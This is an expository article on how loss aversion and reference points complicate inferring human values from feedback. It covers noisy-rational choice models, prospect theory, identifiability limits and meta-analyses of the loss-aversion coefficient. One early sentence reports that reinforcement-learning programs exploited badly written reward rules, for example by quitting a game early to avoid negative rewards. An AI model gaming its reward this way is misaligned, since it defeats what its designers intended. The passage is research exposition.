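# Loss aversion and reference points in learning human values from feedback

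## How do machines learn goals from human feedback, and what is a reference-dependent preference?

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, so that a machine can pursue it. Designers of AI systems use it because they often cannot write the goal down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what such a rule would look like for a household robot or for a car in busy city traffic. They also collect cases in which programs exploited a badly written rule, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. Value learning replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. Arbital's *The easy goal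 inference problem is still hard* lists three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer their preferences, and act to improve the world according to them.

The middle step needs a theory of how preferences turn into behaviour. Most methods assume simply that people choose what they want, apart from random mistakes. But psychologists and economists have found that people often judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and that they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A person's answer may therefore depend on both their goal and their reference point, and a learner that ignores the reference point may infer the wrong goal.

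### Feedback as evidence about a hidden reward

The feedback usually comes as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the machine infers a reward function that would make the performance a good one (inverse reinforcement learning). Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations have to be good, that a machine learning from them struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. In a comparison, the person picks one of two behaviours, such as two robot paths or two chatbot answers. In a rating, the person scores a single behaviour, with a thumbs-up or a mark out of five.

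Lindner and El-Assady (2022) point out in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that comparing is often easier than scoring. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture that covers practice into 2026, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains language models on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that these kinds of feedback have a common form. Each is a choice from a set of options, by a person who tends to pick the option with the highest reward. The learner can't see the reward function, but the choice is evidence about it. In a comparison, the person sees both options. In a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have shown. Nobody lists these, so the learner has to guess what they were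 and may guess wrong. Ratings fit the common form less directly. Jeon and colleagues treat approval as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected it to do, and disapproval as the reverse.

So even a standard account of the thumbs-up includes a point of comparison. But it treats the expectation only as one more option with its own reward. The expectation does not change how much any outcome is worth to the person, as it could if their preferences were reference-dependent.

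The link from reward to choice is a formula that goes by several names: the noisy-rational model, the Boltzmann model and, for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip. At β = 1 the person picks A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and at β = 3 the probability is about 0.95. As β grows without limit, the errors vanish, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the other. For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and people make more errors when the gap is narrow. Lambert gives the same formula as the basis of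 reward modelling for language models but omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the reward function from the person's choices. For example, it might start with even odds on two candidate reward functions, one in which A is worth one unit more than B and one in which B is worth one unit more than A. With β = 1, a single choice of A moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first candidate. A second choice of A moves them to 7.4 to 1, and a third to 20 to 1, while a choice of B would undo one of these steps. A larger β makes each choice count for more, so at β = 3 the first choice of A moves the odds to 20 to 1.

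### Noise and bias

This calculation works well even when people make random errors. If the true gap is one unit and β is 1, the person picks B by mistake in about 27% of trials. A's share of the choices will typically be within four or five percentage points of 73% after 100 independent answers, and within about half a point after 10,000. The random deviations cancel out over many answers, so the learner converges on the right gap.

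Now suppose that something about the question, such as wording that presents A as giving something up, lowers the appeal of A by 1.5 units every time. The person acts on an apparent gap of minus 0.5 and picks A in only 38% of trials. Collecting more answers makes the 38% estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards 73%, so a learner that allows only for noise becomes more confident that B is the better option. Changing β can't fix this, because with any positive β the model predicts that the person will pick the better option more than half the time.

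Adjusting β can still help with some biases. In simulations with short-sighted raters, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a learner that fitted β to the person recovered the reward from comparisons better than one that fixed β at 1. A fitted β lets the learner give less weight to unreliable answers, but it contains no information about which way those answers are biased. The paper also notes that a bias can affect one kind of feedback and not another. For example, someone who misjudges how a robot's actions will turn out gives distorted demonstrations but can compare two finished runs without making that error.

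Most methods assume that people give noisy but unbiased feedback. Lindner and El-Assady consider this assumption plainly wrong, and argue that feedback depends on the person and the context and changes during an interaction. They also observe that B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates irrational feedback, does not base its errors on research into cognitive biases. That research would be useful here because it describes some biases precisely enough to write them as formulas.

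### Gains, losses and the reference point

A reference-dependent preference is one that changes when the reference point moves. The reference point is the outcome a person counts as neutral, and researchers debate what fixes it. The best-known theory of such preferences is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of small outcomes as gains, losses or neutral outcomes, such as keeping things as they are, rather than as states of wealth.

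Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. Let x be the distance of an outcome from the reference point. Its value is then

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for a loss

The loss aversion coefficient λ is how many times as much a loss weighs as a gain of the same size, so a λ of 1 would mean no loss aversion. The median estimate of λ was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman allowed the exponent to differ between gains and losses, but the median was 0.88 for both. With these values, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of minus 129.5. An exponent below 1 also produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The first $100 of gain adds 57.5 and the second adds only 48.4, and the same pattern holds for losses.

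The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts on a computer in three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. The sample is small and rather unusual, and researchers still dispute the size of λ. But some of the evidence does not depend on fitting a curve. The median student wanted a possible win of $101 before an even chance of losing $50 was as attractive as not gambling. The median was $202 for a possible loss of $100 and $280 for a possible loss of $150.

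These data contain both noise and bias. The students valued six of the gambles again in a different session, and their two sets of valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average, so individual answers were inconsistent. But the ratio of about two to one appears in the medians, where random error should largely cancel.

Loss aversion is different from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, and a person can show one without the other. On the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, a gamble worth $142 on average, so people avoid risk over gains. But a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $128, so people accept a worse average for the chance of losing nothing. Part of this pattern comes from probability weighting, the tendency to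 give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. Each of the 25 students in their study mostly avoided risk when a gain was likely and mostly sought it when a loss was likely.

Two of the problems show how the reference point affects preferences. In one, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum, and gave the sum that would make the two equally good. The possible loss had grown by $30, and the median student wanted the possible win to grow by $62. In the other problem, Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything. The students now compared an even chance of winning $50 or $120 with an even chance of winning $20 or some larger sum. The worse outcome was again worse by $30, but the median student wanted the better outcome to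 grow by only $29.

Aversion to risk over total wealth can hardly explain the drop, since $70 is too small a part of anyone's wealth to matter so much. Loss aversion explains it, because the $30 fell among losses in one problem and among gains in the other. A learner that treated the $62 as a stable measure of how these students value money would poorly predict their answers to the second problem.

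### Consumption utility and gain-loss utility

The value function covers only departures from the reference point. But an outcome also has some worth apart from any comparison, and the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, put that part back. In their model the utility of an outcome c, for a person with reference point r, is

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

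Here m(c) is consumption utility, which depends only on the outcome, and n(c|r) is gain-loss utility, which depends on how the outcome differs from the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin measure the size of a gain or loss by the difference in consumption utility, m(c) − m(r), so losing a $10 bill hurts more than losing a paper clip. In the simplest version of the model, a gain adds η times its size to utility and a loss subtracts ηλ times its size, where η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to consumption utility. The model counts goods and money separately, so buying shoes can bring a gain in shoes and a loss in money.

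In a scaled-up version of Kőszegi and Rabin's shoe-shopping example, a pair of shoes gives a shopper consumption utility equal to $100 regardless of what she expected, with η = 1 and λ = 2.25. If she came to the shop expecting to buy the shoes at the asking price, leaving without them would be a loss, so she will pay up to $162.50. If she came expecting to buy nothing, the shoes count as a gain and the money as a loss, so she will pay no more than about $61.50.

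A learner that treats her purchases as plain noisy choices would estimate the reward of the shoes at about $160 or about $60, depending on what she expected. Whether this is an error depends on what the learner should optimize. If the aim is her consumption utility, the shoes are worth $100 and both estimates are wrong. But Kőszegi and Rabin count the sensation of gain or loss as a real part of utility. If her disappointment at leaving empty-handed is likewise part of what she cares about, the right estimate varies with her expectations, and a learner that removes their effect leaves out part of what she values.

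The λ in this model differs from the one that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, because total utility here also includes consumption utility, which treats small gains and losses equally. For small changes, a loss lowers total utility by 1 + ηλ for every 1 + η that a gain of equal size raises it. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the ratio is therefore 1.625, and an overall ratio of 2.25 requires λ = 3.5. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimate in this model without converting it would understate loss aversion.

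This leaves three questions for value learning. The first is whether a learner can recover a person's goal at all when the person's answers also depend on a reference point that the learner cannot observe. The second is whether it helps to build loss aversion into the learner's model of the person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning the biases from data instead, on the grounds that people are so complex that any bias a designer assumes will be somewhat wrong. The third is how much harm a wrong model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) stresses that no model of a person will ever be perfect. If small errors in the model could lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward, nobody could guarantee that a machine built on that model would avoid catastrophic behavior.

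## Why can the same answers point to different goals?

A person's answers can depend on a hidden reference point as well as on their goal. Whether a learner can still recover the goal is a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people produce their answers as identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of those answers contains enough information to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. More data can overcome noise, but if two goals predict the same answers, the learner can't distinguish them however many answers it collects.

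Some ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, does not change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a learner that knows the person is noisily rational can recover the reward only up to a shift that depends on the person's situation, and that this shift leaves the best policy unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same difficulty for economists who estimate preferences from choices over time. The ambiguity is much worse when the learner doesn't know how the person turns goals into choices.

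### Any goal fits, given the right planner

In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. To rule out a lack of data as the problem, they suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. More observation therefore wouldn't help, and the learner's only remaining task is to split the known behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

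Far too many pairs of reward function and planner fit the same behaviour. Any reward function, even one that values only the number of red cars in the street, fits a person's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces what that person actually does. Mindermann and Armstrong call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour rules out no reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. They compare the result with Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without an extra premise. Watching an ideally rational person in many different environments can resolve some other ambiguities about reward, but it does not necessarily resolve this one.

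Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Perhaps a learner could do likewise. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. So no pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Unfortunately, some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

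- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each action they would take and 0 for every other action.
- The person hates everything they do, and the planner picks the worst available action every time.

A designer could exclude these by hand, but another pair is harder to rule out. Suppose we take the planner and reward function that best match our own judgement of the person, reverse the sign of the reward, and alter the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds, or wants to be ill and systematically fails.

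Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a detailed account of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get the size of every such effect right.

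This part of the argument seems less secure. It shows that the reasonable pair needs a long program, but any program for the behaviour must reproduce the same effects. If people do act on their goals in biased ways, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the reasonable pair. Mindermann and Armstrong present the claim as a conjecture and acknowledge that the measure depends on the choice of programming language. The reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

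### How much does a learner have to assume?

The result rules out learning a person's goal without any assumptions about them, but hardly any practical method attempts that. The noisy-rational model already excludes the reversed pair, because a positive β means the person tends to pick what they prefer. However, the model cannot represent bias. Mindermann and Armstrong think there are many options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. They hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and lapses, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

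One approach is to assume the general form of a bias and infer its strength. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled a person who plans ahead but may hold false beliefs, and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that plans change as a reward gets closer. Their program inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements around a small grid. A few movements often fit several sets of preferences. The program could then keep several explanations, which covered the range that human observers gave for the same movements. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes another assumption, that a person's way of acting stays fixed while they are being observed.

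But knowing the form of a person's bias is not always enough to infer their goals. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who divides the value of a reward or cost t steps away by 1 + t. A gym membership costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercise costs 16 and the benefits are worth only 15, so the person goes home. Should a machine help this person to exercise or to go home? Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, their behaviour alone does not generally determine the reward well enough to identify the right policy, even if the learner has the correct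 model of how they discount.

Asking people to state their reward functions would not reliably identify their goals either. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan note that the same biases might distort those reports, and that an experimenter with wrong assumptions about the biases would never find out. They therefore test their methods on simulated people, whose rewards are known.

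Skalse and Abate's theorem is about discounting, so it does not settle whether a learner can tell a person's loss aversion apart from their goal. We can work through the simplest case of loss aversion by hand.

### Two questions about speed and safety

In an invented example, a car is learning how its owner wants it to drive. It asks whether she would accept 1 unit less of safety in return for 1.5 more units of speed. The figures that follow are calculated from this example and don't come from an experiment.

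Let w1 be the weight she puts on speed and w2 the weight she puts on safety. Suppose that she judges only by gains and losses from the way the car drives now. A gain of x units of speed then adds w1·x, a loss of x units subtracts λ·w1·x, and safety works the same way. Keeping the present style is worth zero. With β = 1, the probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5·w1 − λ·w2)))

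The car has three hypotheses about her. She may weight speed and safety equally and have no loss aversion. She may give safety twice the weight of speed and have no loss aversion. Or she may weight the two equally and have a loss aversion of λ = 2.

| Hypothesis | Accepts 1.5 speed for 1 safety | Already has the faster style, accepts going back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
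| Safety counts double, λ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights, λ = 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

If she accepts in 38% of trials, the car can reject the hypothesis that she weights speed and safety equally and has no loss aversion. Losing a unit of safety lowers the value to her by 2 units whether safety counts double or the weights are equal and losses count double, so even a million answers to this question would leave those two hypotheses tied. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the first pairs a noisily rational planner with a reward that favours safety, while the second pairs a loss-averse planner with a reward that treats speed and safety alike. The two hypotheses also recommend different driving, because the faster style is half a unit worse on the reward that favours safety and half a unit better on the one with equal weights.

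The two hypotheses predict different answers when the reference point moves. Suppose the owner has driven with the faster style until it feels normal, and the car offers to go back. She would now lose 1.5 units of speed and gain 1 unit of safety. If safety counts double, the added safety outweighs the lost speed, and she accepts in 62% of trials. If she is loss averse with equal weights, the lost speed counts as 3 and the added safety as 1, so she accepts in 12%. Each refusal shifts the odds by a factor of 2.3 towards loss aversion, and each acceptance shifts them by a factor of 5.2 the other way. Three refusals in a row would take even odds to nearly 13 to 1.

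The sum of the owner's two acceptance rates in the table is also a simple sign of loss aversion. Without loss aversion, she picks the faster style equally often from either starting point, so the rates add up to 1. Loss aversion makes her tend to stay where she started, which lowers the sum to 0.5.

This depends on the reference point having moved. If the owner still regards the old style as normal, an offer to go back is the original question in reverse. She would accept it in 62% of trials under either hypothesis, so her answers would again fail to distinguish the two. A second question can therefore help only if the learner also knows what she compares the options with.

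Two acceptance rates do not determine all three unknowns. Rates of 0.38 and 0.12 also fit an owner who cares slightly more about speed than safety, with weights of about 0.54 and 0.44 and a λ of 3. The two questions are enough to distinguish the three hypotheses in the table, but the car must vary the amounts on offer to measure λ and the weights.

### Exchange rates from both sides

The car can adjust the amount of speed until the owner accepts half the time. At that point the gain and the loss balance, and β no longer matters, because a gap of zero gives a probability of one half at any β.

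Starting from the safer style, suppose that she requires x units of speed to give up one unit of safety. The balance is w1·x = λ·w2, so

x = λ·(w2/w1)

Starting from the faster style, suppose that she would give up y units of speed to gain one unit of safety. Now speed is the loss, the balance is w2 = λ·w1·y, and

y = w2/(λ·w1)

Multiplying x by y cancels λ, and dividing x by y cancels the weights. Therefore

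w2/w1 = √(x·y) and λ = √(x/y)

The loss-averse owner with equal weights demands 2 units of speed to give up a unit of safety but would give up only 0.5 to get it back. The geometric mean of the two rates, √(2 × 0.5), is 1, which matches her equal weights, and the square root of their quotient, √(2 / 0.5), is 2, which is her λ. An owner who counts safety double has an exchange rate of 2 in both directions, so her weight ratio is 2 and her λ is 1. A learner with answers from only the safer side would see an exchange rate of 2 for both owners.

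The formulas assume that loss aversion is equally strong for speed and for safety. If it is λ1 for speed and λ2 for safety, the exchange rates become x = λ2·(w2/w1) and y = w2/(λ1·w1), and the same calculation gives

√(x·y) = (w2/w1)·√(λ2/λ1) and √(x/y) = √(λ1·λ2)

So the learner gets a distorted weight ratio and an average of the two coefficients. An owner with equal weights, no loss aversion for speed and a λ2 of 4 for safety would have exchange rates of 4 and 1. From these rates, the learner would calculate that she gives safety twice the weight of speed and has a λ of 2 for both. Someone with those values would have the same exchange rates, so measuring the rates more precisely would not distinguish the two.

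This difficulty occurs in real data. *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time* (De Borger and Fosgerau, 2008) analysed 16,559 hypothetical choices by 2,131 Danish car drivers. Each driver considered changes to a recent trip, which served as the reference point. The median driver would pay 8.7 kroner to save an hour, but wanted 38.4 kroner to accept an extra hour. In other questions, an hour was worth 14.6 kroner when drivers chose between saving time and saving money, and 24.9 kroner when they chose between losing time and losing money.

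With only the first two figures, a learner that assumed a single coefficient would estimate λ at about 2.1 and the value of an hour at 18.3 kroner. The other two figures show that this assumption is wrong, because the choice between two gains and the choice between two losses would give the same value for an hour if drivers were equally loss averse about time and money. Comparing each mixed trade with the choice between gains gives a λ of about 1.7 for money and 2.6 for time, which agrees with De Borger and Fosgerau's finding that drivers were more loss averse about time.

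The value of an hour apart from any reference point depends on whether people give time its true weight when they gain it or when they lose it. An hour is worth 14.6 kroner in the first case and 24.9 in the second. De Borger and Fosgerau assume that people underweight gains by the same factor as they overweight losses, which puts the value at roughly 18 to 19 kroner. In the piecewise-linear version of the model, all three assumptions fit the choices equally well.

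The model's general form passed a test. It implies that the product of the two mixed exchange rates equals the product of the other two, and imposing that restriction barely worsened the fit. But the test doesn't show which of the three readings is right, and De Borger and Fosgerau say they can't verify their symmetry assumption. A learner has to make assumptions like this one, which the data can't confirm.

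The worked example has so far left out consumption utility. Adding it changes less than one might expect. If consumption utility uses the same weights as gain-loss utility, λ in the exchange-rate formulas gives way to the overall ratio of losses to gains in Kőszegi and Rabin's model,

(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

The geometric mean still gives the ratio of the weights, but the square root of the quotient now gives only this combined figure. A result of 2 fits both λ = 3 with η = 1 and λ = 2.5 with η = 2, so choices of this kind can't separate η from λ. This matters for the goal itself only if gain-loss utility is part of what the person wants.

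### When does a choice reveal loss aversion?

Many common kinds of feedback involve no trade between a gain and a loss. Suppose a person ranks a sure gain of $50, no change and a sure loss of $50. The ranking is the same whether λ is 1, 2 or 10, because more money is better on both sides of the reference point and λ changes only how steeply value falls on the losing side. The same is true of any ranking of sure outcomes on a single scale, however many outcomes it includes. A ranking can depend on λ only if at least one option combines a gain with a loss, such as a trade between two attributes or one of Tversky and Kahneman's mixed gambles.

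People's errors can add some information about λ. With β = 1 and λ = 2, the noisy-rational formula predicts that a person will pick the better of two gains that differ by one unit in 73% of trials, and the better of two losses that differ by one unit in 88%. De Borger and Fosgerau found this kind of pattern in questions where one trip was both faster and cheaper than the other. When the better trip was an improvement on the driver's recent one, 17.0% of drivers kept the recent trip. When the recent trip was the better one, only 4.3% chose the alternative. But a learner can estimate λ from such error rates only if it assumes that β is the same for gains and losses, because someone who pays more attention when they might lose something would produce a similar pattern.

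Uncertainty makes choices more informative in another way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a person who must choose between two actions without knowing which is correct. For example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. (This use of "loss" is unrelated to loss aversion.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)·c, and not treating has an expected loss of q·(1 − c). Treating therefore minimizes the expected loss whenever q is at least c.

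So the doctor's preferences show up as a threshold. A doctor who starts to treat at a probability of 20% acts as if a missed heart attack were four times as bad as a needless treatment. To find the threshold, the learner needs decisions about patients on either side of it. Laidlaw and Russell proved that an estimate of c will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observed decisions is at least

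log(2/δ) / (p·ε)

where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, the number rises to 738.

Now suppose that every patient arrives with a conclusive test result. The doctor treats everyone who is having a heart attack and nobody else, and would do so for any c between 0 and 1. These decisions therefore contain no information about how the doctor weighs one mistake against the other. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can learn c reliably in this case, however many decisions it observes.

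The theorem extends to some decision makers with quite serious limitations, provided the learner knows what form those limitations take. For example, a hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, but use those two measurements as well as possible. The learner can still recover c at a similar rate if it knows which information the doctor uses. Otherwise, it needs more decisions and some further technical conditions. But if the learner assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, it can't identify c even with unlimited data.

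Laidlaw and Russell assume, however, that people minimise expected cost, and they leave prospect theory to future work. This matters because loss aversion can lead people with different values to make the same decisions. Suppose a doctor with a λ of 2 thinks a missed heart attack is twice as bad as a needless treatment. If she experiences the missed heart attack as a loss and the needless treatment only as a forgone gain, loss aversion doubles that ratio to four, and she treats when the probability of a heart attack is at least 20%. A colleague with no loss aversion who thinks a missed heart attack is four times as bad would make the same decisions. To tell them apart, the learner would have to see them in a setting where the needless treatment is the loss and the missed heart attack is the forgone gain. There, the loss-averse doctor's threshold would rise to 50%, while her colleague's would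 stay at 20%.

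## How loss averse are people?

A learner that sees only one side of a trade has to assume a value of λ to interpret the answers. In the earlier example, the car owner's answers from the safer side meant that she weighted safety twice as much as speed if λ was 1, and the two equally if λ was 2. With Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25, she would seem to care slightly more about speed. Psychologists have published hundreds of estimates of λ, but they disagree about the average and about whether loss aversion explains the behaviour at all.

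### Gambles and prices

Most researchers measure λ with mixed gambles. They offer a person an even chance of winning G or losing L, and vary G until the person is indifferent between gambling and not gambling. If the value of money is proportional to its amount on each side of the reference point, and the person gives the two halves of the gamble equal weight, then

λ = G/L

Tversky and Kahneman's median student would risk losing $50 only for a chance to win at least $101. If value is proportional to money, that answer gives a λ of about 2.0. On a curve with an exponent of 0.88, it gives (101/50)^0.88, or about 1.9, and probability weighting can shift the figure again. An estimate of λ therefore depends partly on the curve the researcher chose to fit.

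The value of λ can also depend on the unit of money. Suppose someone's value curve has an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and a λ of 2 when amounts are in dollars. In cents, the same curve has a λ of about 1.26. This doesn't happen when the two exponents are equal, but not every study makes them equal. Subtle differences in how researchers define loss aversion can also change their conclusions. *Gender effects for loss aversion* (2024) re-examines data from almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. An earlier analysis of those data had found that the difference between men and women depended on which of four common definitions the researchers used.

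A second method compares buying and selling prices. Researchers give some people a mug and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it, and ask other people for the highest price they would pay. Suppose everyone values gaining the mug at $4. Sellers experience giving it up as a loss, so they ask for 4λ dollars. If buyers also experience the payment as a loss, they will pay at most 4/λ dollars, and the ratio of selling price to buying price is λ². But buyers may not count ordinary spending as a loss, in which case they will pay up to $4 and the ratio is λ. So if sellers ask for twice as much as buyers will pay, λ could be about 1.4 if buyers treat the payment as a loss, or 2 if they don't.

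The two methods can also disagree because they involve different losses. A money gamble measures loss aversion for money alone, while the mug prices reflect loss aversion for both money and mugs. The Danish drivers described earlier were more loss averse about time than about money, so the coefficient need not be the same for every good.

### Why do the averages differ?

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) made the largest attempt to combine the estimates, in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. They collected 607 estimates from 150 articles reported between 1992 and 2017, and put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. They left out most studies of buying and selling prices. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain that most of the researchers who ran those studies had not set out to estimate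 λ, and that converting their prices into coefficients would have meant imposing assumptions on their work.

The narrow interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual studies vary much more. The middle half of the 607 estimates runs from 1.34 to 2.38, and the extremes are 0.04 and 23.46. After allowing for sampling error, Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 0.74 between papers. Under the skewed (log-normal) distribution they fitted, about 95% of papers would have an underlying λ between 0.9 and 3.8. The study features they coded, including method, participants and location, explained only 14.4% of the variance, so a designer can't narrow the range much by knowing how a task resembles past experiments.

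Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise a group. In the 85 cases where a study reported both the mean and the median of its participants' coefficients, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high coefficients pull a mean upwards. A learner meant to describe a typical person should use the median figure.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) obtained a much lower average of 1.31. They used only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. The lower end of their confidence interval was 1.1, and only six of the 19 data sets showed statistically significant loss aversion. They fitted the same model to every data set, which removes the differences between researchers' methods, but the 19 data sets are a small and possibly unusual selection. A third meta-analysis,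 by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), covered shoppers' choices between brands and found a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies.

Selective publication might also have raised the larger average. Brown and colleagues found that unpublished papers reported coefficients about 0.27 lower than published ones, which would put λ near 1.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. The more precise estimates also tend to fall between 1 and 2, while the very high ones are imprecise, which is a common sign of publication bias. But Brown and colleagues think a better explanation is that λ can't fall below zero, which makes low estimates look artificially precise. Their argument is plausible, and bringing the average down to 1 would take a lot of missing studies.

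Yechiam and Zeif (2025) make a different objection in the re-analysis *Loss aversion is not robust*. According to *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026), they report that the estimated λ depends on the range of gains and losses that a study offers. The regression in Brown and colleagues' working paper has no variable for this range, so it could not have detected the effect. If most experimenters offer larger gains than losses, adding more of their studies will make the average more precise without removing the distortion. *From strong exceptions to parameter spaces* (2025) warns more generally that when many studies share similar settings, a meta-analysis can inherit a selection bias that is hard to detect.

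### Changing the range of amounts

Experimenters have some reason to offer larger gains than losses. If they expect people to want about $2 for every $1 at risk, offering gains up to $40 and losses up to $20 gives a good mix of acceptances and refusals. Walasek and Stewart (2015) tested whether the choice of range affects how loss averse people appear. They varied the largest gain and the largest loss on offer, and asked people to accept or refuse gambles with an even chance of winning or losing.

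Loss aversion appeared when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but disappeared when the two ranges were equal. When losses covered the wider range, people gave gains more weight than losses. Chen describes the loss aversion estimates as ranging from below 1 to well above 2.

Walasek and Stewart were testing a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among the other amounts that come to mind. This would produce an apparent λ that depends on the ranges of gains and losses, even in a person with no special dislike of losses. Suppose gains are spread evenly up to $40 and losses evenly up to $20. A loss of $10 is larger than half the losses, and a gain of $20 is larger than half the gains, so the two feel equally large and the person seems to have a λ of 2. If we swap the ranges, a loss of $20 feels as large as a gain of $10, and λ appears to be 0.5.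 With equal ranges, λ appears to be 1.

People would produce the same figures if they habitually accepted about half of the offers they got, so the pattern does not prove that they judge by rank. Either explanation is a problem for value learning, because a machine that chooses its own questions also chooses the range of gains and losses. A car that offered its owner large gains in speed for small losses of safety might make her look loss averse, and then treat loss aversion as one of her traits.

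### Loss aversion or reluctance to act?

Some critics accept the behaviour but doubt the explanation. In an exchange experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe, 56% of people with nothing to trade chose a mug over chocolate. Nearly nine in ten of those who started with a mug kept it, but only one in ten of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug. Loss aversion predicts this pattern, because owners would feel giving up their item as a loss. However, people might also keep what they have out of inertia, because they don't care enough to trade. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) reports that the marketing researcher David Gal came to suspect this after running a mug experiment in which most people didn't seem to care much either way.

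Gal and Rucker (2018) developed this into a general critique of loss aversion. Collins (2019) reviews the dispute in *The case against loss aversion* and concludes that inertia and other explanations can account for much of the evidence from studies of ownership and the status quo. He thinks risky bets may provide better evidence, but only under certain conditions, such as when the stakes are large enough to matter.

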